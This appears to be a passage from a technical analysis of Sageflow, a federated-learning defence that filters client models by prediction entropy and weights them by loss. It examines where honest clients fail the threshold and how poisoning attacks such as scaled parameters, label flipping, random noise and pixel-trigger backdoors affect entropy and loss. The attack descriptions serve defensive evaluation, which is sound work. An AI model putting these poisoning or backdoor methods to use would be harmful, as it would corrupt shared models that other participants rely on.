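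These networks were overconfident, since the photographs belonged to none of the classes they were trained on and no prediction could be right. But they were much less confident than on their own test images. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability fell from 0.949 to 0.757 on the ImageNet photographs, and the MNIST network's fell from 0.991 to 0.492 on the grey ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a general tendency towards overconfidence on unfamiliar data. This does not necessarily help the filter, because overconfidence is relative to accuracy and can occur even when absolute confidence falls.

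An honest client can even fail the filter because it trained its model more carefully. Hein and colleagues developed a training method that makes a network's predictions less confident on noise. On CIFAR-10, the test error was slightly lower with this method, 8.44% instead of 8.87%. But on pictures of house numbers, the average top probability fell from 0.800 to 0.263, so the average entropy was at least 1.34 nats. If a server used those pictures as public data with a threshold of 1, it would reject an honest client for using this method.

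### Seven honest clients and two attackers

Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of individual clients' models directly. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among clients by drawing each class's shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard way to simulate non-IID data, and it does not limit clients to two classes. The public data came from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's. Clients 8 and 9 were malicious, adding noise in one case and training on randomly flipped labels in the other.

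| Client | Entropy, noise attack | Entropy, label-flipping attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 8 (malicious) | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 9 (malicious) | 2.08 | 2.02 |

The honest clients' models were consistently more confident than the attackers' models, as the filter requires, but they were not confident in absolute terms. Their average entropy was about 1.1 nats. Client 6's model was as uncertain as one that splits its probability evenly among slightly more than four classes.

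With Park and colleagues' usual threshold of 1, the server would reject both attackers and five of the seven honest clients. In both cases, the global model would learn only from the data of clients 2 and 3. Any threshold between 1.46 and 2.02 would have separated all the honest clients from the attackers.

The paper does not state a unit for these values. They are probably in nats, because common machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default. If they were in bits, a threshold of 1 nat (1.44 bits) would reject at most one honest client in either case.

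The experiment does not show why the honest clients were so uncertain. They had more varied data than Sageflow's clients, and the public images were unfamiliar. Either could have raised the entropy. The figures, which come from nine clients in one setup, show that a threshold suited to one federation can fail in another, but not how often that happens.

Huang and colleagues call the differences among honest clients "heterogeneous sharpness". They considered a manually set threshold too sensitive in practice and instead adjusted each client's weight by minimising the entropy of the combined model. The differences are a problem there too, because minimising entropy tends to favour the few honest clients with the lowest entropy.

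### When the right answer is uncertain

Some tasks have no single right answer for a given input. If class $q$ is correct with probability $\pi_q$, the expected cross-entropy loss of a prediction $P$ is

$$-\sum_q \pi_q \ln P_q = H(\pi) + \sum_q \pi_q \ln \frac{\pi_q}{P_q}$$

The last sum is zero when $P = \pi$ and positive otherwise. Guo and colleagues note the standard result that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. The best possible model's predictions therefore have the same entropy as the task. If three diagnoses are equally likely given a scan, a perfect model has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on that scan, and a model that gives one diagnosis a probability of 99% has a higher expected loss.

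The formula shows only that better training can lead to higher entropy. Real networks train on a limited number of examples, each usually with one label, and can memorise those labels instead of learning the probabilities. How uncertain an honest client's model becomes on ambiguous data therefore has to be measured, and the calibration studies above do not establish this for federated clients.

The clearest case is next-word prediction, where a language model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. "The capital of France is" has one obvious continuation, but many words could follow "she opened the". If ten words were equally likely, a perfect model would have an entropy of 2.30 nats. The maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 is 10.8 nats, so 1 nat is a very strict limit. A damaged model that predicts "the" everywhere with 99% probability could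 easily pass the filter, while a good model might fail. This follows from the mathematics, not from an experiment, as Park and colleagues tested Sageflow only on image classification.

Having many classes causes a milder version of the same problem. A threshold of 1 nat is 43% of the maximum entropy with ten classes, 22% with a hundred and 14% with a thousand. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network on all the data in one place, and its average entropy on the CIFAR-100 test images could still have been as high as 1.71 nats.

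### Honest training methods that reduce confidence

Label smoothing deliberately makes the training targets less certain. Instead of giving the correct class a target of 1, a client might give it 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. A model that matches these targets exactly has an entropy of

$$-0.91 \ln 0.91 - 9 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.50$$

With label smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, so training no longer widens this gap without limit. The model's entropy still falls below a threshold of 1, but by a smaller margin. With a thousand classes, the same amount of smoothing gives an entropy of 1.01, so even a model that fits the smoothed labels perfectly fails the threshold.

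Smoothing also removes the protection that two-class clients had. The smoothed targets assign 8% of the probability to the eight missing classes, more than the 6% that the bound allows. A model that splits the rest evenly between its own two classes gives each of them 0.46 and each missing class 0.01, so its entropy is 1.08. Without smoothing, an even split would have had an entropy of 0.69 and passed.

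These values assume that models match their targets, but real models match them only roughly. The effect of smoothing on calibration varies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that models trained with smoothing were the best calibrated before any later correction. In Chu and colleagues' federated runs with FedAvg, smoothing raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 10.52% to 15.61% but lowered it on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, from 4.17% to 3.75%. Calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures do not show how smoothing changed entropy.

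Clients can also train for calibration directly. Chu and colleagues' method, NUCFL, adds a penalty to each client's loss for the difference between its model's average confidence and accuracy. The penalty is larger when the client's model resembles the global model. On CIFAR-100 with FedAvg, one version of NUCFL reduced calibration error from 10.52% to 6.14% and raised accuracy from 61.34% to 62.05%. Dong-Jun Han co-wrote both the NUCFL and Sageflow papers.

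Reducing overconfidence should increase entropy, but the change here was probably modest. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so average confidence was at most about 72% before and 68% after. Chu and colleagues did not measure the entropy of clients' models or combine their method with a filter. Calibration and entropy-based filtering still conflict in principle, because a well-calibrated model is only as confident as it is accurate, so a client with a difficult task will look uncertain.

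### The first rounds

A new network with small random parameters gives all classes similar scores, so the entropy of its predictions is close to the maximum. Each client's training lowers the entropy, but one round may not be enough to make the model confident. In a task with ten classes, a client with data from only two can make its model confident quickly by pushing the other eight scores down on every example, while a client with data from all ten has to train its model to tell them apart first.

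A strict threshold could prevent training from starting. If every model in the first round is too uncertain to pass and the server keeps the old global model, the clients begin the next round from the same parameters and return similarly uncertain models, which the server also rejects. This did not happen in Park and colleagues' runs, though they plotted entropy by round and gave no values for the first rounds in the text. The risk is an inference from how the filter works, and it is greatest for hard tasks with short local training.

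### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from a finished model. The common method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise before each step. In experiments, models trained this way were more confident, although one might expect them to be less so.

*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared private and ordinary training on three image tasks and four text tasks. Private training gave a higher calibration error on all seven, and the private models were overconfident. On Food101, a set of food photographs, accuracy fell from 82% to 76% while calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.154. In a simple example with two classes, the private model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1.

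Controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues pointed to the shortening of gradients, called clipping, as the likely main cause. The reason may be that, under the loss function, a confident mistake produces a large gradient that would normally pull the scores back. Clipping weakens that correction but leaves the small gradients of correctly classified examples unchanged. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) also found overconfidence with the usual form of clipping, and reported that an alternative, global clipping, greatly reduced it. Zhang and colleagues found that global clipping reduced the error to 0.102 on Food101 but made almost no difference on the text tasks.

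An entropy filter would therefore not obviously reject an honest client that uses DP-SGD. The client's model may be overconfident. If the client then corrects the model's probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, the entropy of its predictions rises again. Their correction reduced calibration error about threefold on average, with little loss of accuracy.

Under local differential privacy, clients that do not trust the server with their exact updates may also add noise to the finished update before sending it. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that this noise can make it harder for the server to tell honest updates from malicious ones. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which is about banks and hospitals, similarly says that shortening updates and adding noise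 to them changes the statistics that defences use to separate honest updates from malicious ones.

Neither paper is about prediction entropy, but Huang and colleagues' noise attackers had entropies above 2. An honest client that adds noise for privacy alters its model in a similar way. The filter might reject that model, depending on how much noise the client adds, and the noise could raise entropy in some networks and lower it in others.

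### Who bears the cost of a wrong rejection

A rejected client loses its influence on the global model, which may then work poorly for the people whose data the client holds. Suppose only one of ten hospitals treats a certain rare disease. If its scans are hard to interpret and its model fails the entropy test in every round, the global model never learns from those scans. The other nine hospitals also receive a model that cannot recognise the disease.

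*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that established defences may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. This finding does not directly apply to entropy filtering, because rare data do not necessarily make a model uncertain. A client with two unusual but easily distinguished classes may have a very confident model. The clients most at risk from an entropy threshold are those with ambiguous cases, poor-quality inputs, many similar classes or data that differ from the public set. Minority groups may be among them, for instance if the server collected its public data mainly from the majority, but nobody has shown this for Sageflow.

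The harm can also build up from round to round. When the server leaves out a client's model, the next global model is no better on that client's data. The client then starts from a poor model and returns another uncertain one, which the server rejects again. A client with easier data has a model that becomes more confident through the shared training and keeps passing the filter.

Sageflow keeps no record of earlier failures, so a client rejected in one round can contribute in a later one. An operator could still use the test results to decide whom to pay or invite back. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) says that honest participants that a defence misclassifies could suffer damage to their reputation, be excluded from future tasks, lose payments and have fewer chances to collaborate. It recommends that developers compare the harm of excluding a legitimate client with the risk from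 an undetected attacker. With Huang and colleagues' nine clients, a threshold of 1.7 would have avoided this trade-off by excluding only the two attackers. But the server can only choose that value if it already knows how uncertain its honest clients' models are.

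## Which attacks make a model uncertain, and which leave it confident?

An attack makes a model uncertain if it shrinks the scores that go into the softmax or trains the model on contradictory labels. A model stays confident if the attack enlarges those scores or trains it on wrong but consistent labels, so an entropy threshold lets it through.

### Why −0.1w gives nearly uniform predictions

In Park and colleagues' main attack, a malicious client trains a model $w$ and sends −0.1$w$. Each layer of their networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds biases and, except at the end, applies ReLU. If a unit's input becomes ten times smaller and stays positive, ReLU's output also becomes ten times smaller, so the shrinkage in one layer multiplies with the shrinkage in the next. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves the exact rule. Multiply the weights of each layer $l$ by a factor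 $\sigma_l$ (positive, if the layer uses ReLU) and its biases by $\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_l$, and the scores of an $L$-layer network become

$$f_{\text{scaled}}(x) = \sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_L \, f(x)$$

Scaling every layer by 0.1 shrinks the scores of Park and colleagues' three-layer Fashion-MNIST network to a thousandth, and those of their four-layer MNIST network to a ten-thousandth. Their CIFAR-10 network, VGG-11, has eleven layers in its standard form, so its scores would shrink to 10⁻¹¹ of their original size.

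Suppose an honest three-layer model scores one class 8 higher than the other nine, with an entropy of 0.03 nats. The shrinkage reduces the gap to 0.008, so the favoured class has a probability of 0.1007 and each of the others 0.0999. The entropy is then 2.303 nats to three decimals, the same as for a uniform prediction, and the loss is between 2.295 and 2.303 whichever class is correct.

The real attack departs from the rule in two ways. First, the attacker multiplies every bias by −0.1, whatever its layer, so the last layer's biases reach the scores at a tenth of their size instead of a thousandth. This makes little difference. If those biases originally differed by 1 between classes, the scores now differ by 0.1 and the entropy is still about 2.30. The second departure, the minus sign, matters more. It reverses the input to each unit in the first layer, so ReLU switches off the units that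 were active and switches on the rest. The final scores are small, but they are no longer a scaled copy of the honest model's scores, and the model loses accuracy as well as confidence.

An attacker who sent +0.1$w$, with the biases scaled to match, would preserve the ranking of the classes, so the model would be exactly as accurate as the honest one. The entropy threshold would still reject it. The rejection would be useful, because most of the damage to the averaged model comes from the vector's small size rather than its sign. With a fifth of the clients attacking, FedAvg gives 0.82$w$ if they send +0.1$w$, 0.80$w$ if they send zeros and 0.78$w$ if they send −0.1$w$.

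Batch normalisation complicates the derivation. A batch normalisation layer cancels any linear rescaling of the layers before it (*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, 2021), so the shrinkage would not build up from layer to layer in the same way. The effect would then depend largely on whether the attacker also scales the averages that the layer stores for use after training. Park and colleagues left batch normalisation out of VGG-11, so their results do not cover this case.

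They call −0.1$w$ a "reverse sign" attack, which is easy to confuse with sign flipping. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) defines sign flipping as reversing only the client's update, the change it made to the global model during the round. The resulting model is the global model moved one step in the wrong direction. If the step is small, its entropy stays close to the global model's, so a result for −0.1$w$ does not apply to sign flipping.

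### What the shrinkage does to the global model

The global model's shrinkage to about 0.78$w$ also compounds from layer to layer. In one round, the model's scores fall to about 0.78³ = 47% of their previous size in a three-layer network, 37% in a four-layer one and 6.5% in an eleven-layer one. A gap of 8 shrinks to 3.8 with three layers, which raises the entropy from 0.03 to 0.82 nats, and to 0.5 with eleven, which raises it to 2.29 nats.

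So one round of the attack can make a deep global model's predictions almost uniform, and honest clients must then use part of the next round to rebuild its confidence. FedAvg's accuracy under this attack was lowest with the eleven-layer network and highest with the three-layer one. This fits the arithmetic, although the datasets also differ in difficulty.

If an operator switched the filter on only after several unprotected rounds, honest clients would start from a model whose predictions are nearly uniform. Some of their models might not become confident enough in one round to pass.

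### Why a loss test fails

A loss of 2.3 is unremarkable among clients that hold two classes each. An honest client that is always 99% sure of one of its own two classes has a loss of about 5.4, and a client with much less confidence can still exceed 2.3. If a model's loss on its own classes is close to zero, its overall loss exceeds 2.303 once its average loss on the other eight exceeds 2.303 / 0.8 = 2.88, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6% on the correct class.

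The entropy ceiling for two-class clients makes this almost unavoidable, because it protects a model only if the eight missing classes together get less than about 6% of the probability. Forgetting those classes guarantees a low entropy but produces a high loss. If the model spreads the 6% evenly, each missing class gets 0.75%, and the overall loss is at least 0.8 × 4.89 = 3.9.

Real clients' models do forget some classes during local training. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after local training with very uneven class shares. The local models fitted their own mix of classes well but tended to lose the global model's accuracy on classes that were rare or absent in their data. *Learning Critically* (2025) found the same forgetting on non-IID CIFAR-10.

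Park and colleagues plotted entropy and loss over a 100-round Fashion-MNIST run with the −0.1$w$ attack. The attackers' entropy was far above the honest clients', while loss did not separate the two groups. They also tested Zeno+, a defence by Xie and colleagues that discards a model if its loss on public data exceeds the current global model's loss by more than a set amount. It did poorly, which Park and colleagues attribute to the poisoned models not standing out by loss early in training. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because a freshly initialised global model also makes nearly uniform predictions, with a loss of around 2.3, so a client model with uniform predictions does no worse. Once such models enter the average, they keep the global model's loss high, and the comparison remains uninformative.

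Loss weighting without the entropy filter could even help the attackers. If eight honest clients have the extreme loss of 5.4 and two attackers have a loss of 2.3, setting $\delta = 1$ raises the attackers' combined weight from 20% to 37% and lowers the average from 0.78$w$ to 0.59$w$.

A stricter loss test would do worse on the same ten clients. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes each model's loss on trusted data, splits the losses into a low and a high cluster, and averages only the models in the low one. Here the low cluster would contain only the two attackers. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that honest clients hold IID or similar data, which makes low loss a sensible sign of honesty, but clients that each hold two classes violate that assumption.

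### Ten times larger instead of ten times smaller

If 20% of clients are attackers and each sends −10$w$, FedAvg gives 0.8$w$ − 2$w$ = −1.2$w$, so the global model's weights change sign and grow in magnitude.

Park and colleagues report that the poisoned model's loss increases when the factor goes from 0.1 to 10, and that Zeno+ then works too, as long as no clients are slow. They did not plot entropy for this attack, so the rest of this paragraph is a derivation. Scaling each layer by a factor of ten makes the scores of a three-layer network roughly a thousand times larger. A gap of 0.01 between the two highest scores becomes a gap of 10, and softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class. The entropy should therefore be close to zero, and the filter should accept the model. However, the sign reversal might make every unit in some layer output zero. Only the biases after that layer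 would then reach the scores, and the entropy would depend on them.

The second defence handles the attack. A model that is confidently wrong with gaps in the thousands has a loss in the thousands. With eight honest models at a loss of 1 and two poisoned ones at 1,000, the attackers' combined weight is 0.025%. Even after multiplication by −10, they change the average by only about 0.25%.

Sageflow's model poisoning runs with attack ratios between 0.2 and 0.6 used a factor of 10, as did its comparison with Multi-Krum. If the derivation is right, the good results in those runs came from loss weighting, so they are not evidence that the entropy threshold works against a majority of attackers.

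### Flipped labels: confidence depends on consistency

The confidence of a model trained on flipped labels depends on how predictable the false labels are. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes flipping with a transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives the label $j$. For a clear image of class $i$, row $i$ is the distribution of training labels. The prediction with the lowest expected loss matches that distribution, so it has the same entropy.

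Suppose an attacker flips a share $r$ of the labels in each class and spreads them evenly over $m$ wrong classes. The best-fitting prediction then has entropy

$$H = -(1-r)\ln(1-r) - r\ln r + r \ln m$$

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the label is false, and the last measures the uncertainty about which false label it is. For an attacker who holds all ten classes and whose model fits its labels perfectly, the results are:

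| Labels flipped | Entropy (nats) | Loss against the true labels | Is the most probable class correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, over nine wrong classes | 1.79 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Half, to one wrong class | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| All, over nine wrong classes | 2.20 | Unlimited | No |
| All, to one wrong class | 0 | Unlimited | No |

A threshold of 1 nat rejects the model in the first row, which still classifies every image correctly, and accepts the model in the last row, which misclassifies every image. When labels can be flipped to only one wrong class, entropy is highest when the attacker flips half of them. Flipping all of them makes the model less accurate and more confident than flipping half.

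Park and colleagues used the attack in the last row, changing every label $i$ to $i+1$. Other papers often test similar schemes. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) shifts the labels by one and turns 9 into 0, while Kritharakis and colleagues reverse the order, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. All three schemes replace each class with exactly one other, so the attacker's model learns from labels that are as consistent as the honest ones, but with the class names exchanged.

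In Park and colleagues' federation, two-class clients also keep their protection under this attack. An attacker with threes and sevens labels them as fours and eights, which is still only two labels, so the same entropy ceiling applies. In their Fashion-MNIST run with this attack, attackers and honest clients had similarly low entropy, so the server could not tell them apart.

The label-flipping attackers that Huang and colleagues tested had entropies above 2 nats. They used the attack in the first row, in which each attacker changes half its labels (the default setting) to wrong classes chosen at random. Such flips also give a client examples of every label, even if its images come from only two classes, so training no longer pushes any class's score down on every example. The two papers agree once the type of flipping is taken into account, because whether entropy catches a label-flipping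 attack depends on how the labels are flipped.

The attackers' models in Huang and colleagues' experiments had entropy above 1.79, the value for a perfect fit to the flipped labels. This is plausibly because the public images came from a different dataset. Huang and colleagues also tested flips to a single wrong class at the same rate, for which the formula gives 0.69, but their published entropy plot does not include that attack.

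Given enough training, a network can memorise individual false labels instead of settling on the average, which makes it more confident on its training images than the formula allows. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on false labels in CIFAR-100. The model trained on those labels reproduced 59.2% of them, while one trained only on other examples reproduced 0.6%. The added confidence need not extend to the server's images, and Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that it did not extend far in their setup.

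Honest clients make labelling errors too. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark in which 40% of each client's labels are wrong. Some clients always confuse the same classes, while others make errors at random across all classes. With ten classes, the formula gives 0.67 nats for clients with consistent errors and 1.55 for those with random errors. A threshold of 1 nat would therefore keep a hospital that systematically mistakes one disease for another, but exclude one whose staff make the same number of errors at random.

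### How well loss separates flipped labels

The server has to rely on loss to detect consistent label flips, and the two-class setting weakens that signal too. If every model is 99% sure of one of two classes on every image, an honest client has a loss of 5.4 and a client with flipped labels has a loss of at most 6.8. With $\delta = 1$, the attacker would keep at least four-fifths of an honest client's weight.

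Park and colleagues measured a much clearer difference, with relatively high losses for flipped-label models. This is probably because real honest clients start from the global model and only partly forget the other classes. The loss axis in their plots runs to 25. An average loss of 25 would mean a typical probability of about 10⁻¹¹ on the correct class, so errors can raise the loss far more than in the 0.99 example.

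Their two accounts of the attackers' loss seem to conflict. In the supplement, they treat a flipped-label model's loss as far above any honest model's. In the main paper, they explain Zeno+'s weaker results against label flipping by saying that the attackers' loss was not much higher than the global model's. Both can be true if Zeno+ had already accepted enough poisoned models to raise the global model's loss.

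### Random noise

Papers use "noise attack" for several things, including replacing a model's parameters with random numbers and adding random numbers to an honest update. Huang and colleagues measured entropies above 2 nats under a noise attack, but it is unclear which kind they used. The label on their plot suggests added noise, but the attack defined in the paper replaces the parameters with values drawn from a normal distribution or from the distribution normally used to initialize the network.

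Small noise should make a model uncertain, while large noise should make it confident. If a unit has $n$ inputs from a ReLU layer and random weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by about $\sigma\sqrt{n/2}$. With 512 inputs and $\sigma = 0.01$, that factor is 0.16, and three layers shrink the signal to about 0.4% of its original size. The model's predictions are then close to uniform, as they are under −0.1$w$. With $\sigma = 1$, the factor is 16, three layers enlarge the signal about 4,000 times, and the model is extremely confident in arbitrary answers. Huang and colleagues' figures fit the small-noise case.

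The noise in Kritharakis and colleagues' tests is closer to the second. Their attackers add a random number with mean 0.25 and variance 1 to every parameter, which is very large for a neural network's weights. A loss test should catch such a model easily. An entropy threshold probably would not, though Kritharakis and colleagues did not measure entropy. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* instead scales the noise to the size of an honest update to make the result look plausible. The poisoned model then stays close to the global model, and its entropy may not change much.

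### Small changes that hide among honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that with 20% of participants corrupt, small but well-chosen changes to the parameters halved a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy. The defences of the time did not detect these changes. The Min-Max attack similarly keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

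Both attacks limit the distance between parameters, and neither is designed to change confidence. A small enough change to the parameters alters the scores only slightly, so each poisoned model's entropy should be close to an honest one's. This argument is weaker for non-IID data, because honest updates then lie far apart and Min-Max can make a large change. Huang and colleagues ran both attacks but did not plot entropy for either.

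Their entropy-based method stayed accurate under both attacks, which could mean that entropy exposed the attackers or that the attacks did little harm. *FedReview* (2024) found Min-Max ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence. It argues that earlier tests used single gradients or a few training steps, whereas real clients train for longer, which prevents the malicious update from cancelling the honest ones.

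### Entropy and loss by attack

The last row covers backdoors, where a model behaves normally on ordinary images. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), which studies federated learning without a central server, looks for unusually low entropy near the trigger, whereas Sageflow's threshold tests for high entropy. All values are in nats, for ten classes.

| Attack | Entropy on public data | Loss on public data | Basis |
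|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1$w$ | About 2.30 | About 2.30, often no higher than an honest two-class client's | Derived; Park and colleagues measured the same pattern |
| −10$w$ | Probably near 0 | Very high | Entropy derived; Park and colleagues report the rise in loss |
| All labels flipped to one wrong class | As low as honest clients' | High | Park and colleagues measured both |
| Half the labels flipped to one wrong class | 0.69 | 0.69 on the classes the client holds | Derived |
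| Half the labels flipped at random | 1.79 derived, 2.02–2.03 measured | 0.69 on the classes the client holds | Huang and colleagues measured entropy; loss derived |
| Small random parameters | About 2.30 | About 2.30 | Derived; Huang and colleagues measured 2.03–2.08 for noise |
| Large random noise | Probably near 0 | Very high | Derived |
| A Little Is Enough, Min-Max | Probably close to honest clients' | Probably close to honest clients' | Derived, with no entropy measurements |
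| Backdoor | Probably close to honest clients' on ordinary images, very low near the trigger | High if the attacker scales the model up, otherwise close to honest clients' | *Beyond Passive Aggregation* for the trigger; Park and colleagues for the scaled attack's loss; the rest derived |

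## How well did Sageflow work when it was tested?

In its developers' tests, Sageflow prevented most of the damage from attacks by a fifth of the clients, though it slowed one kind of backdoor attack rather than stopping it. Its accuracy fell when half the clients flipped labels. Two later tests by other researchers, both on handwritten digits, gave conflicting results. Accuracy stayed near 99% under almost every attack in one test, but in the other it sometimes collapsed when 40% of the clients were malicious.

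### The main comparison

Park and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each with data from two of ten classes. In every round the server picked 20 clients, four of them malicious. The public data were a random 2% of the training images, or 1,200 each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attackers either sent −0.1$w$ or shifted every label by one. In the backdoor tests, the server picked ten clients per round, one of them malicious.

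The comparison included FedAvg, the loss test Zeno+, and RFA (robust federated averaging). RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the client models. For backdoors, the table gives the attack success rate (lower is better), which is the share of images with the trigger that the global model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

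| Attack and measure | Dataset | FedAvg | Zeno+ | RFA | Sageflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1$w$, accuracy | MNIST | 22.16% | 24.09% | 95.9% | 97.55% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 33.70% | 31.08% | 68.01% | 86.65% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 16.43% | 65.47% |
| Flipped labels, accuracy | MNIST | 93.58% | 94.11% | 96.73% | 97.60% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 81.54% | 84.03% | 83.07% | 85.14% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 58.02% | 57.88% | 65.02% | 64.46% |
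| Scaled backdoor, success rate | MNIST | 99.99% | 0.45% | 67.25% | 0.39% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 99.88% | 2.94% | 66.6% | 1.71% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 98.07% | 3.07% | 86.86% | 2.14% |

Sageflow's advantage was largest under the −0.1$w$ attack on CIFAR-10, where RFA's accuracy was barely above chance. RFA probably failed because the honest clients' models, each trained on two classes, lie far apart, while the attackers' shrunken vectors lie close together near zero and all pull the median in the same direction. This shrinks the median, and the shrinkage compounds through the layers of a deep network.

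Label flipping did much less damage. FedAvg, which has no defence, came within 6.4 percentage points of Sageflow on CIFAR-10 and within about 4 on the other two datasets. RFA was 0.56 points ahead of Sageflow on CIFAR-10, but each figure is an average of three runs with no spread reported, so that gap is too small to show which defence is better.

The comparison also lacks a run without attackers, which would show how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. The closest substitute is OracleSGD, an idealised baseline in which the server is given the list of honest clients and averages only their models. Park and colleagues tested it against the −0.1$w$ attack with some slow clients. OracleSGD reached 86.91% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 66.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.54% and 66.48% for Sageflow. In this setting, Sageflow therefore achieved nearly all the accuracy that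 a server could gain from having that list.

### Adding slow clients

In the next set of tests, each client's model arrived zero, one or two rounds late, with equal probability. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | −0.1$w$, accuracy | Flipped labels, accuracy | Scaled backdoor, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno+ | 9.21% | 10.00% | – |
| RFA, ignoring late models | 10.00% | 64.51% | – |
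| RFA, waiting for half the clients | 10.00% | 62.13% | 82.26% |
| RFA, waiting for all clients | 17.17% | 58.51% | 81.74% |
| RFA with Sageflow's grouping | 10.00% | 64.18% | 90.79% |
| FedAsync with Sageflow's filter and loss weighting | 53.03% | 51.28% | 91.34% |
| Sageflow | 63.76% | 64.87% | 5.56% |

The dashes mark runs that Park and colleagues left out because the global model did not learn at all. They compared the methods after equal running time, so a server that waited for every client completed fewer rounds. Its lower accuracy is therefore partly due to slowness rather than the attack.

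RFA failed under −0.1$w$ when the server ignored late models. Even on MNIST, its accuracy was 10.04%, compared with 96.20% when the server waited for every model. RFA's geometric median offers protection only while malicious models are a minority. If each of 16 honest and four malicious models has a one-in-three chance of arriving on time, the malicious ones make up at least half of the on-time models in about 4% of rounds. That is one or two of the MNIST run's 40 rounds, and each can shrink the global model drastically.

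Sageflow also outperformed the alternatives when delays ranged up to eight rounds. On FEMNIST, with delays of up to two rounds and the −0.1$w$ attack, it reached 86.78%, while the best alternative, FedAsync with Sageflow's filter and loss weighting, reached 80.19%.

The test closest to a real application used chest X-rays in three classes: normal, Covid-19 and viral pneumonia. Park and colleagues gave 15 images to the server and 23 or 24 to each of ten clients, one of them malicious. Only Sageflow worked against both −0.1$w$ and flipped labels. But the test set had only 66 images, so each image changes accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With three classes, entropy cannot exceed ln 3 = 1.10 nats, so the usual threshold of 1 would separate honest clients from attackers only by a narrow margin. Park and colleagues do not state which threshold they used in this test.

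### What the filter adds to loss weighting

Park and colleagues also ran Sageflow on Fashion-MNIST with only the entropy filter and with only loss weighting. They report that using one without the other made the global model significantly worse, but they published the results as curves, without numbers. Some of their other runs help to separate the effects of the filter and the weighting.

The filter is essential under the −0.1$w$ attack. Park and colleagues tested several thresholds, including 2.5 and 10, which are above the maximum entropy for ten classes (2.303 nats). Every model passes at these thresholds, so only loss weighting remains. Accuracy in these runs was very poor on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Most of the 55-point gain over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the filter.

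Under label flipping, the attackers' models make confident predictions and pass the entropy filter, so Sageflow's gain of 4 to 6 points over FedAvg must come from loss weighting.

FedAsync was also tested with Sageflow's defences. Its server handles one model at a time, so loss weighting has no effect and the entropy filter works alone. On CIFAR-10, this combination reached 53.03% accuracy under the −0.1$w$ attack, far above every version of RFA, but only 51.28% under label flipping, below every version of RFA. The comparison is imperfect because FedAsync also updates the global model differently, but it supports the same conclusion that the entropy filter defends against the −0.1$w$ attack and loss weighting against label flipping.

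### Backdoors

The trigger was a pattern of 12 white pixels in the top-left corner of an image, and the attacker trained its model to assign any image with that pattern to class 2. In the scaled version of the attack, the attacker then enlarged the model's parameters so that the corrupted model would replace the global model after averaging. The attack ran in every round after round 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and after round 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

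For these tests, Park and colleagues divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution instead of giving each client two classes, raised the entropy threshold from 1 to 2 nats, and raised the loss exponent $\delta$ from 1 to 5. An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to an even split among about 7.4 classes, so the filter rejects only models that are close to guessing. But with $\delta = 5$, a model with twice the loss of another gets only 1/32 of the other's weight.

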